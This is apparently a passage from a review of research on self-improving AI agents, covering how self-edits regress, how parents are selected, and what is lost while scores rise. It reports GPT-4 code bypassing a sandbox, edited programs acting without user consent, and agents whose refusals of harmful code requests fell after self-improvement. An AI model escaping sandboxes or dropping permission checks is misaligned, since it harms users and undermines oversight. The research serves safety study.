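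Here a "good" paper is one that the conference accepted. Generation 55 was accurate but harsh, and generation 64 was more balanced, so the agent planned to combine the two. The changes in generation 65 went too far and made the reviewer lenient, which the agent blamed on phrases in the prompt such as "critical yet fair" and "recognize strong work."

The extra columns made the fault much easier to see. If each version judged about 100 papers, chance could partly explain the fall in accuracy from 61% to 52%, but not the rise in the acceptance rate from 53% to 94%. If the agent had stored only its accuracy, the record would have shown that something might be wrong, but not what to fix.

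The diagnosis is plausible, but the agent did not test it by removing only those phrases. The log entries that Zhang and colleagues print end before the corrected version's evaluation, so they do not show whether it recovered. In another run, or perhaps earlier in the same one, the agent had concluded by generation 54 that instructions about attitude were unreliable and that a checklist with fixed decision rules worked better. If it was the same run, the agent made a mistake in generation 65 that it had already warned against in its notes.

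The notes also contain an error. One entry gives generation 64's 53% as the share of papers accepted, and another gives it as the share rejected. The other columns show that it is the share accepted. If half the papers were good, the version accepted 64% of one half and 42% of the other, which averages 53%. The error probably did little harm, but false notes stay in the file as long as true ones, and every later edit may rely on them.

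### Moving the procedure to a new task

The comparison with a frozen procedure measures the whole system, so it does not show directly that the improvement procedure got better. To test that, Zhang and colleagues used imp@k with k = 50 on a new task, which was grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct.

They took one agent from each of five finished runs on paper review and robotics. They chose it by its descendants instead of its own score, using

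G = average over descendants of (descendant's score − agent's score) × 0.6^d,

where d is the number of edits between the two. A descendant that scored 10 points higher after one edit adds 6 points to this average before division, and one that did so after three edits adds only 2.2.

To find out which part of the agent mattered, they split its accumulated code changes by file and built agents with only the new task policy, only the new improvement procedure, both or neither. All of these agents started at or near zero on the grading task, again mostly because of the answer format.

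| Part transferred | Median imp@50 | Each of the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 |
| Task policy only | 0.100 | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 |
| Improvement procedure only | 0.620 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

This is the best evidence so far that a system can improve its own improvement procedure. The transferred procedure worked in all five runs on a task nobody had tuned it for, and the old task policy added almost nothing. Within 50 iterations, the procedure also came close to matching ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader for this benchmark that scores 0.670 on the same test.

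The test does not show how sophisticated the improvement was. Much of the gain again came from getting the format right, and a procedure that had learned only to read the evaluation results might have achieved that. Zhang and colleagues did not try the easy and useful control of adding one sentence to the starting procedure telling it to read the results first. Iterations are also an imperfect measure of effort. An evolved procedure may make more calls to the language model in each one, so some of its advantage could come from doing more work.

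Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine runs had an imp@50 of zero on the same task. People had written the instructions that made those runs successful, and the knowledge in those instructions did not transfer with the agents.

### Little sign of compounding so far

If a better improver keeps improving itself, an early advantage should grow. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on the grading task for 200 iterations, with the improvement procedure editable throughout. Runs starting from the transferred agents reached a median of 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and those starting from the crude original agent reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680), but the difference was not significant.

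The crude agent had caught up, or nearly. The transferred procedure had already reached 0.630 in 50 iterations without editing itself, so 150 more iterations of editing everything, including the procedure, added about a point. The results fit an improver that gets good fairly quickly and then makes little further difference, but they could also reflect a ceiling on the task, since even ProofAutoGrader scored only a little higher. Zhang and colleagues report that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations in all their settings, and they do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

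Another experiment used ProofAutoGrader as the starting task policy and paired it with a transferred improvement procedure. After 200 iterations, the best agent scored 0.700 on the test. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, as the strong starting policy left less room for improvement. The new grader was much better at recognising partial and almost correct solutions, but it recognised 6 percentage points fewer of the fully correct ones.

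### Letting the agent choose the parents

In the main experiments, the agent could not edit the rule that picks parents, although that rule is part of how the system improves. Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed for safety, to make runs comparable, and to isolate the effect of the agent's own edits. If the rule had also changed, a higher score might have come from better edits or from better choices about which version to edit.

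In a separate experiment, they made the rule editable. The system began by picking parents at random, and at each step the newest agent's code chose the next parent. The scores are medians of the average over paper review and robotics:

| Parent selection | Score | Range of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
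| Fixed, written by people | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences was significant. In every run, the agent soon replaced random choice with a version of a standard method called the upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to each agent's score in proportion to

√(ln(total children + 1) / (own children + 1)).

With 50 children in total, an agent with no children gets a bonus of 1.98 and an agent with nine gets 0.63, so the system tries agents with few children before abandoning them. Later edits added terms for diversity, recent progress and stagnation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this complexity made the rules sensitive and kept them from beating the simpler handwritten rule.

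An editable selection rule also weakens an archive's protection. If a self-edit makes the rule always pick the newest agent, the old versions still exist, but the system no longer returns to them and behaves like the version without an archive. But if a faulty rule happens to pick an older parent, the next child may inherit that parent's working rule, which would remove the fault.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

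The handwritten rule also has a weakness, because it assumes that agents with high scores make good parents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in coding agents and proposed a different way to choose parents. Their selection rule stays fixed, while each agent edits its own code as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

They borrow the biological term clade, which means an ancestor and all its descendants. The system estimates an agent's promise by pooling every test in its clade:

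estimated promise = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade.

Suppose agent P passed 12 of 20 tests and its two children passed 9 and 8. Agent Q passed 9, but both its children passed 12. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours P, because P has the higher score and both agents have two children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours Q, because Q's clade (Q and its children) passed 33 of 60 tests, while P's passed 29.

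For each agent, the system draws a random success rate that is plausible given the agent's clade. It then edits the agent with the highest draw, which may not be the one with the highest estimate. Draws vary widely when there are few tests, so a little-tested agent is sometimes chosen. As the budget runs out, the system multiplies the counts, which narrows the range of draws and favours the agents with the highest estimates.

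The system also separates making agents from testing them. It tests one agent on one task at a time. It adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 100 tests it can have about 16 agents, and after 800 about 55. An agent that fails its first few tasks does not use up a full evaluation, and a promising older agent can get more tests.

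Wang and colleagues prove that a system could act as a Gödel machine if it knew the expected score of the best agent each clade will eventually contain. The proof assumes that only the final agent counts, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that each self-edit uses one unit of it. The real system only estimates this score from average pass rates, so the theorem does not guarantee that its edits help.

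### How well do scores predict improvement?

Wang and colleagues used finished runs to measure the weakness in the usual rule. They found the best score among each agent's descendants, then calculated the correlation between those scores and the system's earlier measure of each agent's promise. They included SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent from 2025, which judges an agent by its own score, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. The weighted figures count agents with more tests more heavily.

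| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues calculated the clade estimate without the agent's own tests or the branch containing its best descendant. The estimate still predicted better in every column. In the weighted figures, an agent's own score accounts for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

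Wang and colleagues call this a mismatch between performance and the ability to improve. Some of it must be measurement error, because a score on 60 tasks is uncertain by about 6 points either way, and noise in a predictor weakens its correlation. A clade's pass rate is less noisy than a single agent's because it comes from more tests, and that alone would make it a better predictor. On SWE-bench, the unweighted lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is also fairly small. The results support judging parents by more than one score, but they don't show how often a good coder is a poor editor.

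A high clade score does not prove that an agent has a good improvement procedure. Descendants inherit the task policy, so an agent that codes well but modifies itself badly can still have strong descendants for a while. This does not matter when the aim is to find the best final agent. However, imp@k is a better measure of the procedure because it counts only the gain over the starting point and can be used to compare different procedures on the same starting agent.

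The gain in final scores was modest. With a budget of 800 tests, each system started from the same agent:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

On SWE-bench, the lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60. The Polyglot percentages fit a set of 59 tasks, which would make the lead two tasks there as well. Either lead could be due to chance. The reduction in processor time is more convincing, from 1,231 hours to 517 on SWE-bench and from 2,385 to 347 on Polyglot. However, much of that reduction may come from running edits and tests in parallel.

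A longer run gives firmer evidence that the edits helped. With 8,000 tests on the full 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark, the final agent solved 40.1% and the starting agent 34.8%, a difference of 11 tasks. The winner's curse cannot explain this gain, because the search did not use those tasks. These scores are no longer near the top. Darzi and colleagues cite a later system that reached 78.3% on the 60-task set, though with a different language model.

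### Changing the procedure in the middle of a task

In all these systems, an edit produces a new agent, which is then tested. Two more recent designs let an agent rewrite its improvement procedure while working on a single long problem, and both make bad changes easier to reverse.

In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that searches for better programs, such as faster code for graphics processors. The agent can rewrite how it picks candidates to develop, what it remembers, how it instructs its helper agents and how it diagnoses its own problems, but it cannot change the official scoring function or the total number of attempts.

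The agent decides how many attempts to make before it next reviews its methods, which stay fixed until then. At the review, it looks at the results and may add, replace or withdraw a component. For example, if it notices that most attempts go to one family of programs that has stopped improving, it might add a tool that measures each family's progress and then a selection rule that uses the tool. Each new component comes with a way to remove it, so the agent can withdraw the rule later without losing the programs it has found.

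Ahmed and colleagues report that the agent sometimes corrected or reversed its own earlier revisions and could repair flaws in the procedures it used to revise itself. It had the best results of the search systems they compared on all ten tasks of one algorithm-design benchmark. Its mean held-out score was 20.5% higher than that of EvoX, a system that evolves only some parts of its search.

Organon, like AIDE², returns the best version it has evaluated, so a bad revision wastes attempts but cannot lower the final official score below the starting one. It is more difficult to tell whether a revision was bad, because progress usually slows as a search goes on and a good revision may seem to have failed. The success-story algorithm can similarly undo a good edit when the tasks get harder. Organon's agent also judges revisions with diagnostic tools that it may have rewritten.

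Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Exo*, are more concerned with edits that leave the agent unable to judge anything. One faulty edit can disable both the agent and its means of repair, a danger they call fate-sharing. This probably happened in the Gödel Agent trials that terminated. An edit can also erase the history the agent would need to learn from the mistake.

Exo divides the agent into an editable part and a protected part. The agent can rewrite its prompts, tools, use of memory and strategy for improving itself. The protected part keeps a history to which the agent can add but from which it cannot delete. It also contains a guardian, a separate program that decides whether a new version may take over:

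- If the new version passes the guardian's check, it replaces the old one.
- If it fails, the old version keeps running.

Exo can restore the agent's code, its stored data and its working files separately, so it can undo a bad edit and still keep the record of what went wrong.

By default, the guardian checks only that the new version builds. It would reject a version with a syntax error but accept one with the earlier example's 100-word limit on replies. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that their protection does not guarantee better behaviour or continued progress. They suggest that a stricter guardian could monitor a new version for longer before accepting it.

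In tests by Krentsel and colleagues, self-editing mainly saved money. On held-out tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps, Exo cost 61% less to run than the same starting agent that could not edit itself. Both passed 96.9% of the tasks. The saving was 43% after including the cost of learning. On 20 computer-service incidents, the median time to a diagnosis fell by 35%, with comparable accuracy. The comparison agent could change neither its task policy nor its improvement procedure, so these savings might have come entirely from better tools and shorter prompts, with no improvement in how Exo edits itself.

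## Do stronger models, or systems that edit their own weights, regress less?

Gödel Agent scored much higher when it could call stronger models, but those models were mainly answering the questions. A stronger model might also write better edits. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) found early evidence for this in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, where their self-improving program got better with GPT-4 and worse with two weaker models.

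### An improver applied to itself

STOP starts from a short handwritten program called an improver. The improver takes another program s, a scoring function u and a language model. It prompts the model for several new versions of s, scores them with u and returns the best one.

Since the improver is a program too, it can take its own code as s. It then needs a scoring function for improvers. STOP uses û, which runs a candidate improver on practice tasks and averages the scores of the programs that come out. Each round is

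I(t) = I(t−1)[û, I(t−1), L],

so the current improver writes its successor. Gödel Agent's score ignores the improvement procedure, while û depends on how well it works. But û tests an improver only on the practice tasks, and an improver can be good at those and still be bad at rewriting itself.

In the main experiment's practice task, a program sees labeled strings of ten bits and has to predict the labels of new strings. Each label depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong.

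Average accuracy on new puzzles rose over successive rounds in a set of five GPT-4 runs, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. Only 3 of 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more.

GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. One of its strategies was to replace random pieces of text in a program, with a small probability per line. A short task program often still worked after this, but the improver's own code did not, so the strategy mainly damaged the improvement procedure. When most candidates were harmful, the system could also end up with an improver that returned every program unchanged, which prevented both further damage and further progress.

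The comparison is slightly uneven because the starting improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 wrote complicated programs that ran out of time. This left GPT-3.5 a little less room to improve, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 got worse. Zelikman and colleagues also warn that a run with GPT-4 can get worse from one round to the next. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad improver writes the next one.

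GPT-4 was better in some respects, but it wrote code that bypassed the sandbox, a restricted environment for running untested code, more often than GPT-3.5 did. This happened in 0.42% of GPT-4's 10,000 attempts and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's 10,000.

### Seven improvements in 99 rewrites

AIDE² shows how often a much newer model writes a bad edit. Its outer agent runs on Claude Opus 4.7 and rewrites a research agent that runs on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues graded each version on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness design, with a fixed budget for each task.

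Over eight days, AIDE²'s outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and only seven beat the version they came from. The other 92 had bugs or failed to beat their parent. This 93% failure rate is a share of edits, so it is not comparable with the 92% of Gödel Agent trials that had at least one drop. Two more runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

Some rejected rewrites missed by 0.004 to 0.007, which is within the noise. Others lost 0.02 to 0.09, and one early version scored 0.565, compared with 0.703 for the starting agent. About a quarter of the graded rejects had beaten their parent on the scores visible to the research agent, so a system that selected on those scores might have accepted them.

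The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The gains also held on the four outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final version | Agent built by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (rating) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| Machine-learning engineering (percentile) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| Weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
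| Machine-learning research (improvement) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. The final version clearly beat the starting agent on three of the benchmarks. Weather forecasting showed the largest relative gain, but that result comes from one task with three runs, and the starting agent's results varied widely.

A harness that evolved with one model might harm another, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the final version with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The harness helped all three models in programming contests. In machine-learning engineering, it made no clear difference to Fable 5, the strongest model on that benchmark.

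With a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash in the evolved harness scored 1,858 in programming contests, slightly ahead of Fable 5's 1,796 in the starting harness. A better harness can therefore make up for a weaker model. Part of the benefit may come from avoiding crashes, because 48 contest runs in the starting harness stopped early when their prompts grew too long for the model.

Srikanth and colleagues also let the version from step 47 do the rewriting, in three runs of 50 steps. These runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for runs with the original outer agent. The evolved agent was not obviously worse than the original at making improvements, but a moderate loss or gain could easily go unnoticed in so few runs.

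### Agents that train other models

AIDE² does not change the model's weights, but training does. In *MMPostTrainBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents often made a model worse by training it. Each agent had eight GPUs and 24 hours to improve Qwen3-Omni, an open model that handles text, images, audio and video, on one of eight tasks. Liu and colleagues tested six agents, with three runs per task.

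In 25 of the 48 combinations of agent and task (52.1%), the average final score was below the original model's. Eight of these losses were smaller than 0.25 points. Of the changes larger than one point, 14 were losses and 12 were gains, so the agents were about as likely to make the model substantially worse as substantially better.

The two largest gains are also doubtful. Both came on an audio-video benchmark where 92% of the correct answers are D, so a model can score well by learning to answer D.

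| Agent's model | Average change in points | Tasks below the original |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.73 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.67 | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash | +0.09 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.27 | 4 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.76 | 4 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.12 | 8 of 8 |

The two Claude models had the same harness and limits, so the difference between them is fairly good evidence that a newer model does less damage. But Opus 5 was not better at choosing what to submit. In one image-reasoning run, it produced a version that scored 48.6% on the test but submitted one that scored 43.3%, the largest such gap among the six agents. Liu and colleagues used the test scores to find the best version afterwards, so the winner's curse exaggerates all of these gaps.

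Agents do better when the starting model leaves more room for improvement. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) covers 1,338 runs in which agents trained text models, and the average score rose on all seven benchmarks. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter base model scored 4.5% before training and between 27% and 36% after several common agents had trained it. The developers' own trained version scored 44.8%. The agents in *MMPostTrainBench* started with Qwen3-Omni, which its developers had already trained, so most of the easy gains had already been made.

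However, starting from a raw model does not guarantee a large gain. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which also included raw models, the average change ranged from −0.3 to +2.3 points depending on the agent, and training lowered maths scores.

### A model that edits its own weights

In these experiments, one model trained another. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead had a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights change its own weights without training. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice maths problems and could read and overwrite its weights by writing Python code. It could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare the edited and original weights on the same problems. The software blocked the usual methods of training, so the model had to work out each change itself.

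In eight sessions, the software also checked the chosen edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew the edit in five sessions and submitted it in the other three. Fan and colleagues then tested the submitted edits on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the third edit's 0.5-point gain was not significant, and two earlier sessions had produced no submission.

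Fan and colleagues say that the model in use only got better, because each submitted edit replaced the previous one and the gains came in rising order. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. If the sessions were otherwise independent, three different gains would by chance come in rising order one time in six. A later edit that gained 2 points could also have replaced the one that gained 6.6, since it would still have beaten the original weights.

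The best edit mostly fixed one fault. The original model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, sometimes after it had found the answer. The edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and the model then finished more of its answers. The Rio Times describes a related experiment that fits this pattern. GPT-6 Astra edited a small model that tended to repeat itself, and the model's score on a maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra could not improve a second small model, which rarely repeated itself.

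The smaller Qwen3.5 models did worse, but only one of them ended in a final regression:

| Weights | What happened in the session | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Most of its code failed | No edit |
| 4 billion | Its edits reduced its accuracy to zero in its own tests | Withdrew all edits |
| 9 billion | It submitted an edit that broke it | Fell from 47.5% to 0% |
| 27 billion | Its edit did not do well enough in its tests | Withdrew the edit |

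The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters added random noise to their weights, while the largest model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers. The 9-billion-parameter model also tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong. Its accuracy on those problems could not fall, so the tests could not reveal the damage from its edits.

All four sessions in the table allowed up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) per answer, and no model improved itself at this limit. The largest model improved itself only in sessions with other settings. In one of these, a shorter limit made tests faster and left time for more of them. The model submitted an edit without the software's check on reserved problems, and the edit gained 1.1 points on the held-out problems. The smaller models never had these settings, and each had only one session on its own weights, so the effect of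 size is uncertain.

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote a small part of a copy of the 27-billion-weight model with noise, after which the copy solved none of the held-out problems. The undamaged model found the faulty part and repaired the copy well enough to solve 33% of them, compared with 58.5% for the original. But the repair also changed 19 undamaged parts. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the faulty part, the copy solved 55%, so the extra changes had lowered the score by 22 points. Comparing the repaired copy only with the broken one could not have revealed this loss.

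An undamaged model made this repair, and the editor in the other sessions also kept its original weights. A bad edit could therefore ruin the edited copy but not the editor. If an edited model then edited itself, the same weights would serve as both task policy and improvement procedure, and one bad edit could damage both. Fan and colleagues suggested further rounds like this but did not test them.

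They ask that a person approve each new version a model makes of itself, after an evaluation of its safety and performance. Their tests measured accuracy and whether the model finished its answers, but not safety. As of 26 November 2026, The Rio Times had found no independent replication.

### Model strength and selection rules

Regression rates are hard to compare across these studies because the systems use different rules to select which version to return. AIDE² returns its best version, for example, while Gödel Agent may return its latest. A newer system may therefore regress less often because of its selection rule, even if its edits are no better.

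The comparisons within STOP and *MMPostTrainBench* are better evidence about model strength, because the models worked under the same rules. Both favour the stronger model. Liu and colleagues also changed the rules while keeping the model the same. Their framework, MMResearch, keeps the version that does best on development tasks, starting with the original model, and submits it at the end. It also gives the agent a structured memory and a method for diagnosing errors. The table gives the change from the original model in points:

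| Task | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 with MMResearch | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reasoning | −0.19 | +1.83 | +1.35 |
| Audio reasoning | −5.63 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Video understanding | −1.92 | 0.00 | −1.41 |
| Audio and video together | −7.75 | 0.00 | +2.79 |
| Average | −3.87 | +0.46 | +0.62 |

On average, the older model with MMResearch came close to the newer model without it. On three of the tasks, its score matched the original model's exactly, presumably because it submitted that model unchanged. Most of the benefit therefore came from discarding harmful edits. This prevented a loss on those three tasks but could not raise the score, while Opus 5 gained 2.79 points on one of them.

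## What can be lost while the measured score rises?

Returning the best-scoring version, as MMResearch does, protects only what the score measures. While its score rises, an agent can get worse at other tasks or act less safely. It can also raise the score without solving the intended problem. Most experiments on these losses change only the task policy, not the improvement procedure. The main exception is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents edit the code they use to edit themselves.

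### Performance on other tasks

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, had agents practise on 50 tasks from one group, then 50 from the next, and so on, without telling them when the group changed. After each block, the researchers tested the agent on held-out tasks from every group, including groups it had not practised yet.

These tests separate interference from forgetting. Interference is a fall below the starting agent's score on a group that the agent has not practised yet. Forgetting is a fall after the agent has finished practising a group. Let A(t, k) be the accuracy on group k after t practice tasks, and B(k) the starting agent's accuracy. Then

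interference = average of max(0, B(k) − A(t, k)) over the tests before practice on k begins

forgetting = max(0, A(end of practice on k, k) − A(end of trial, k))

Because of the max, a gain in one test cannot cancel a loss in another.

In one experiment, the agent turned questions into queries for three databases on Formula 1, a programming community and thrombosis. The experiment used GEPA, which rewrites a strategy section in the agent's prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, relative to the starting agent. The −2.5 is calculated from the published averages.

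| After practice on | Formula 1 | Programming | Thrombosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 | +7.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Programming | +3.5 | +1.0 | −3.5 |
| Thrombosis | −2.0 | +0.5 | −3.5 |

After the first block, the agent scored 7.5 points higher on Formula 1, the database it had practised, and lower on the other two. Interference on thrombosis was 3 points, the average of 2.5 and 3.5. The Formula 1 score later fell to 2.0 points below its level before any practice, so forgetting on that database was 7.5 − (−2.0), or 9.5 points.

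Just before practice on thrombosis began, accuracy on it was 2 points below its starting level with Meta-Harness, a method that can edit the agent's prompt, memory, skill files and control code, and 3.5 points below with GEPA. Falls this small may be partly noise, since the unedited starting agent averaged 52.5% on the Formula 1 database in this experiment and 50.7% in another.

In another experiment, accuracy fell further and the cause was clearer. The agent practised on two databases, and then on tasks in which it had to ask a user for missing details. Its accuracy on the later tasks fell by 6.8 points with GEPA and 4.8 points with Meta-Harness before it had practised any of them. Both methods had added instructions to the prompt to explore the data and to test commands before answering. These instructions suit databases, but the prompt applied to every task, so they pushed the agent towards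 looking things up instead of asking the user.

A shared prompt also leads to forgetting, because later practice rewrites the same text. In the three-database experiment, the share of GEPA's strategy text that dated from the Formula 1 block fell from 100% to 75% and then to 40%. In the experiment with missing details, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice into one, from 3,386 characters to 1,034. A 4-point gain on the Formula 1 database had disappeared by the end.

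GEPA showed no forgetting in an experiment with three very different task groups: simulated science experiments, tool use and database queries. It added new sections to the prompt and kept all six science sections word for word, so the prompt grew from 4,372 to 7,621 characters. After practice on science had ended, the science score rose from 4.7 to 7.5 points above its starting value.

However, keeping the old text did not prevent interference. The science instructions had lowered accuracy on tool use by 5.5 points before the agent practised tool use. GEPA kept the old text without being told to, but it condensed the text in the experiment with missing details. A rule against deleting instructions would make this protection more reliable, but the prompt would keep growing.

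Storing advice separately helps only if the system can identify which advice applies. ReasoningBank saves a lesson from each practice task and retrieves the one from the most similar task. It showed no forgetting in the experiment with very different groups. But before it had practised on the thrombosis database, it could retrieve only lessons about the other two databases, and its accuracy fell by 3.5 points, as GEPA's did.

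It also struggled with two groups of nearly identical requests. The agent had to ask for missing details in the first group and act at once in the second. By the end, 52% of the lessons it retrieved for the first group came from the second, and its gain on the first group had shrunk from 12.5 to 4.5 points.

Testing edits before accepting them doesn't solve the problem if the tests come from only one group. Meta-Harness accepts an edit only if it raises accuracy on the current group. This test reduced interference and forgetting mainly by rejecting many edits, which also limited what the agent learned. When Chen and colleagues removed the test in the three-database experiment, the combined loss from interference and forgetting rose from 0.3 to 3.1 points.

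All three methods use a fixed improvement procedure, so these results are about the task policy.

### Acting without permission

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, tested whether programs still acted only with permission after repeated edits. The programs read protected records, wrote files, ran tools or acted on behalf of a simulated user. The researchers counted each permission check as about 10 to 12 units and the action itself as 1. A language model edited each program to lower its total, with instructions to keep every permission rule. The test environment kept its own record of each action, so a program could neither hide an unauthorised action nor pass by refusing everything.

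The clearest losses came in the tasks that required a user's consent. In 72 trials, the average cost had fallen by 70.6% after three rounds, but only 15.3% of the programs avoided unauthorised actions. Many programs saved money by reusing consent that was no longer valid. Trials switched from a safe program to an unsafe one 61 times, and 60 of those switches lowered the cost. An optimiser that measured only cost would have scored nearly all of these switches as improvements.

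Before the fourth round, programs had to pass only 12 of the 24 available tests. After that they had to pass all 24, yet by the twelfth round only 33.3% were safe. Failing a test did not stop a program from running, since the system kept the current program if it and both of its children failed.

Requiring all 24 tests from the start worked much better, and all 288 trials across the four types of task ended with fully correct programs. The average saving was 43%, compared with 61% when the extra tests came later, so part of the larger saving had come from programs that broke the rules or left permitted work undone.

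The models that wrote these edits were fairly weak. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no unsafe programs in 66 related trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also ended all 66 of its trials correctly, but 39 of them had run an unsafe program along the way, which a final test would have missed.

### Failures that outlast many edits

Even a program that passes every test can become unsafe when the rules change. Suppose a system speeds up its program by saving the result of a permission check and repeating the check only when the permission's version number changes. The service then introduces delegated permission, which depends on someone else's permission further up the chain. If that person loses permission, the version number stays the same, and the program keeps acting on the old result. The original, slower program would still be safe because it checks every time.

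Zhang and colleagues introduced changes like this in 48 trials, using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs. In 22 trials, the system was still selecting an unsafe program after 100 edits, even though its archive contained a correct one. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the edits in 24 trials, including all 22 of these, so using a strong model to write the edits did not prevent the problem.

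The failures persisted because the system ranked programs by scores from before the change. In one trial, a program from step 3 had a stored score of 0.108 but scored zero on the new tests. Correct programs from steps 9 and 13 were in the archive, but the system kept choosing the step 3 program until the end. More edits could not fix this because the problem was in how the system selected programs.

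Three changes led to recovery:

- **Updating the stored scores.** When the system retested its archive after the rules changed, it selected no unsafe programs on the original set of tests. On a separate set with new combinations of events, 3 of 48 selected programs were unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores.
- **Falling back to a working version.** In 14 cases, the current program and both children failed. Restoring the starting program ended the failure every time, and keeping the current program never did. This was bound to happen, because the starting program was correct, but a system needs such a rule to stop a known failure.
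- **Editing an earlier version.** From the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds when the model edited the failed version. Only one was unsafe when it edited the starting version instead. The difference nearly vanished with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could usually repair the failed version.

These remedies depend on accurate tests. The fallback also needs a version that works under the current rules, and if there isn't one, the system has to pause until it finds one.

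Zhang and colleagues kept the editing model and procedure fixed, so their results show failures in the task policy. Unsafe behaviour does not always increase. In simulated airline and retail conversations, the researchers found no clear change in how often agents proposed actions after a user had withdrawn consent. In one comparison, agents did this in 42 of 224 cases before the edits and 40 of 224 after.

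### Safety can decline without harmful practice

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for self-improvement that leads to unintended and possibly harmful behaviour. They measured how agents responded to requests for harmful code before and after the agents improved on ordinary programming tasks. One agent added lessons from past work to its memory. In another system, an optimiser changed the workflow, the sequence of steps that produces an answer.

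| What changed | Requests refused, before | After | Harmful requests that succeeded, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

With the new memory, refusals fell by 45 points but successful harmful requests rose by only 20. So in about a quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Telling the agent to treat the memories as references instead of rules raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, so the harm was partly reversible.

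The new workflow produced three answers and combined them into one. This harmless-looking step can favour the most detailed answer, which helps with ordinary programming but makes the answer to a harmful request more dangerous.

Safety also declined when models trained themselves. In one method, Absolute Zero, a single model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Training therefore changes how the model chooses problems, which is part of the improvement procedure, but not the training algorithm. The experiment does not show how much of the decline came from the choice of problems. In the memory and workflow tests, the improvement procedure was fixed.

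Shao and colleagues also had agents create tools for one task and reuse them for another task that carried a security risk. The agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models, with a range of 56% to 76%. Without an earlier score for comparison, this result shows that reuse is risky but not that safety declined.

### A higher score without a solution

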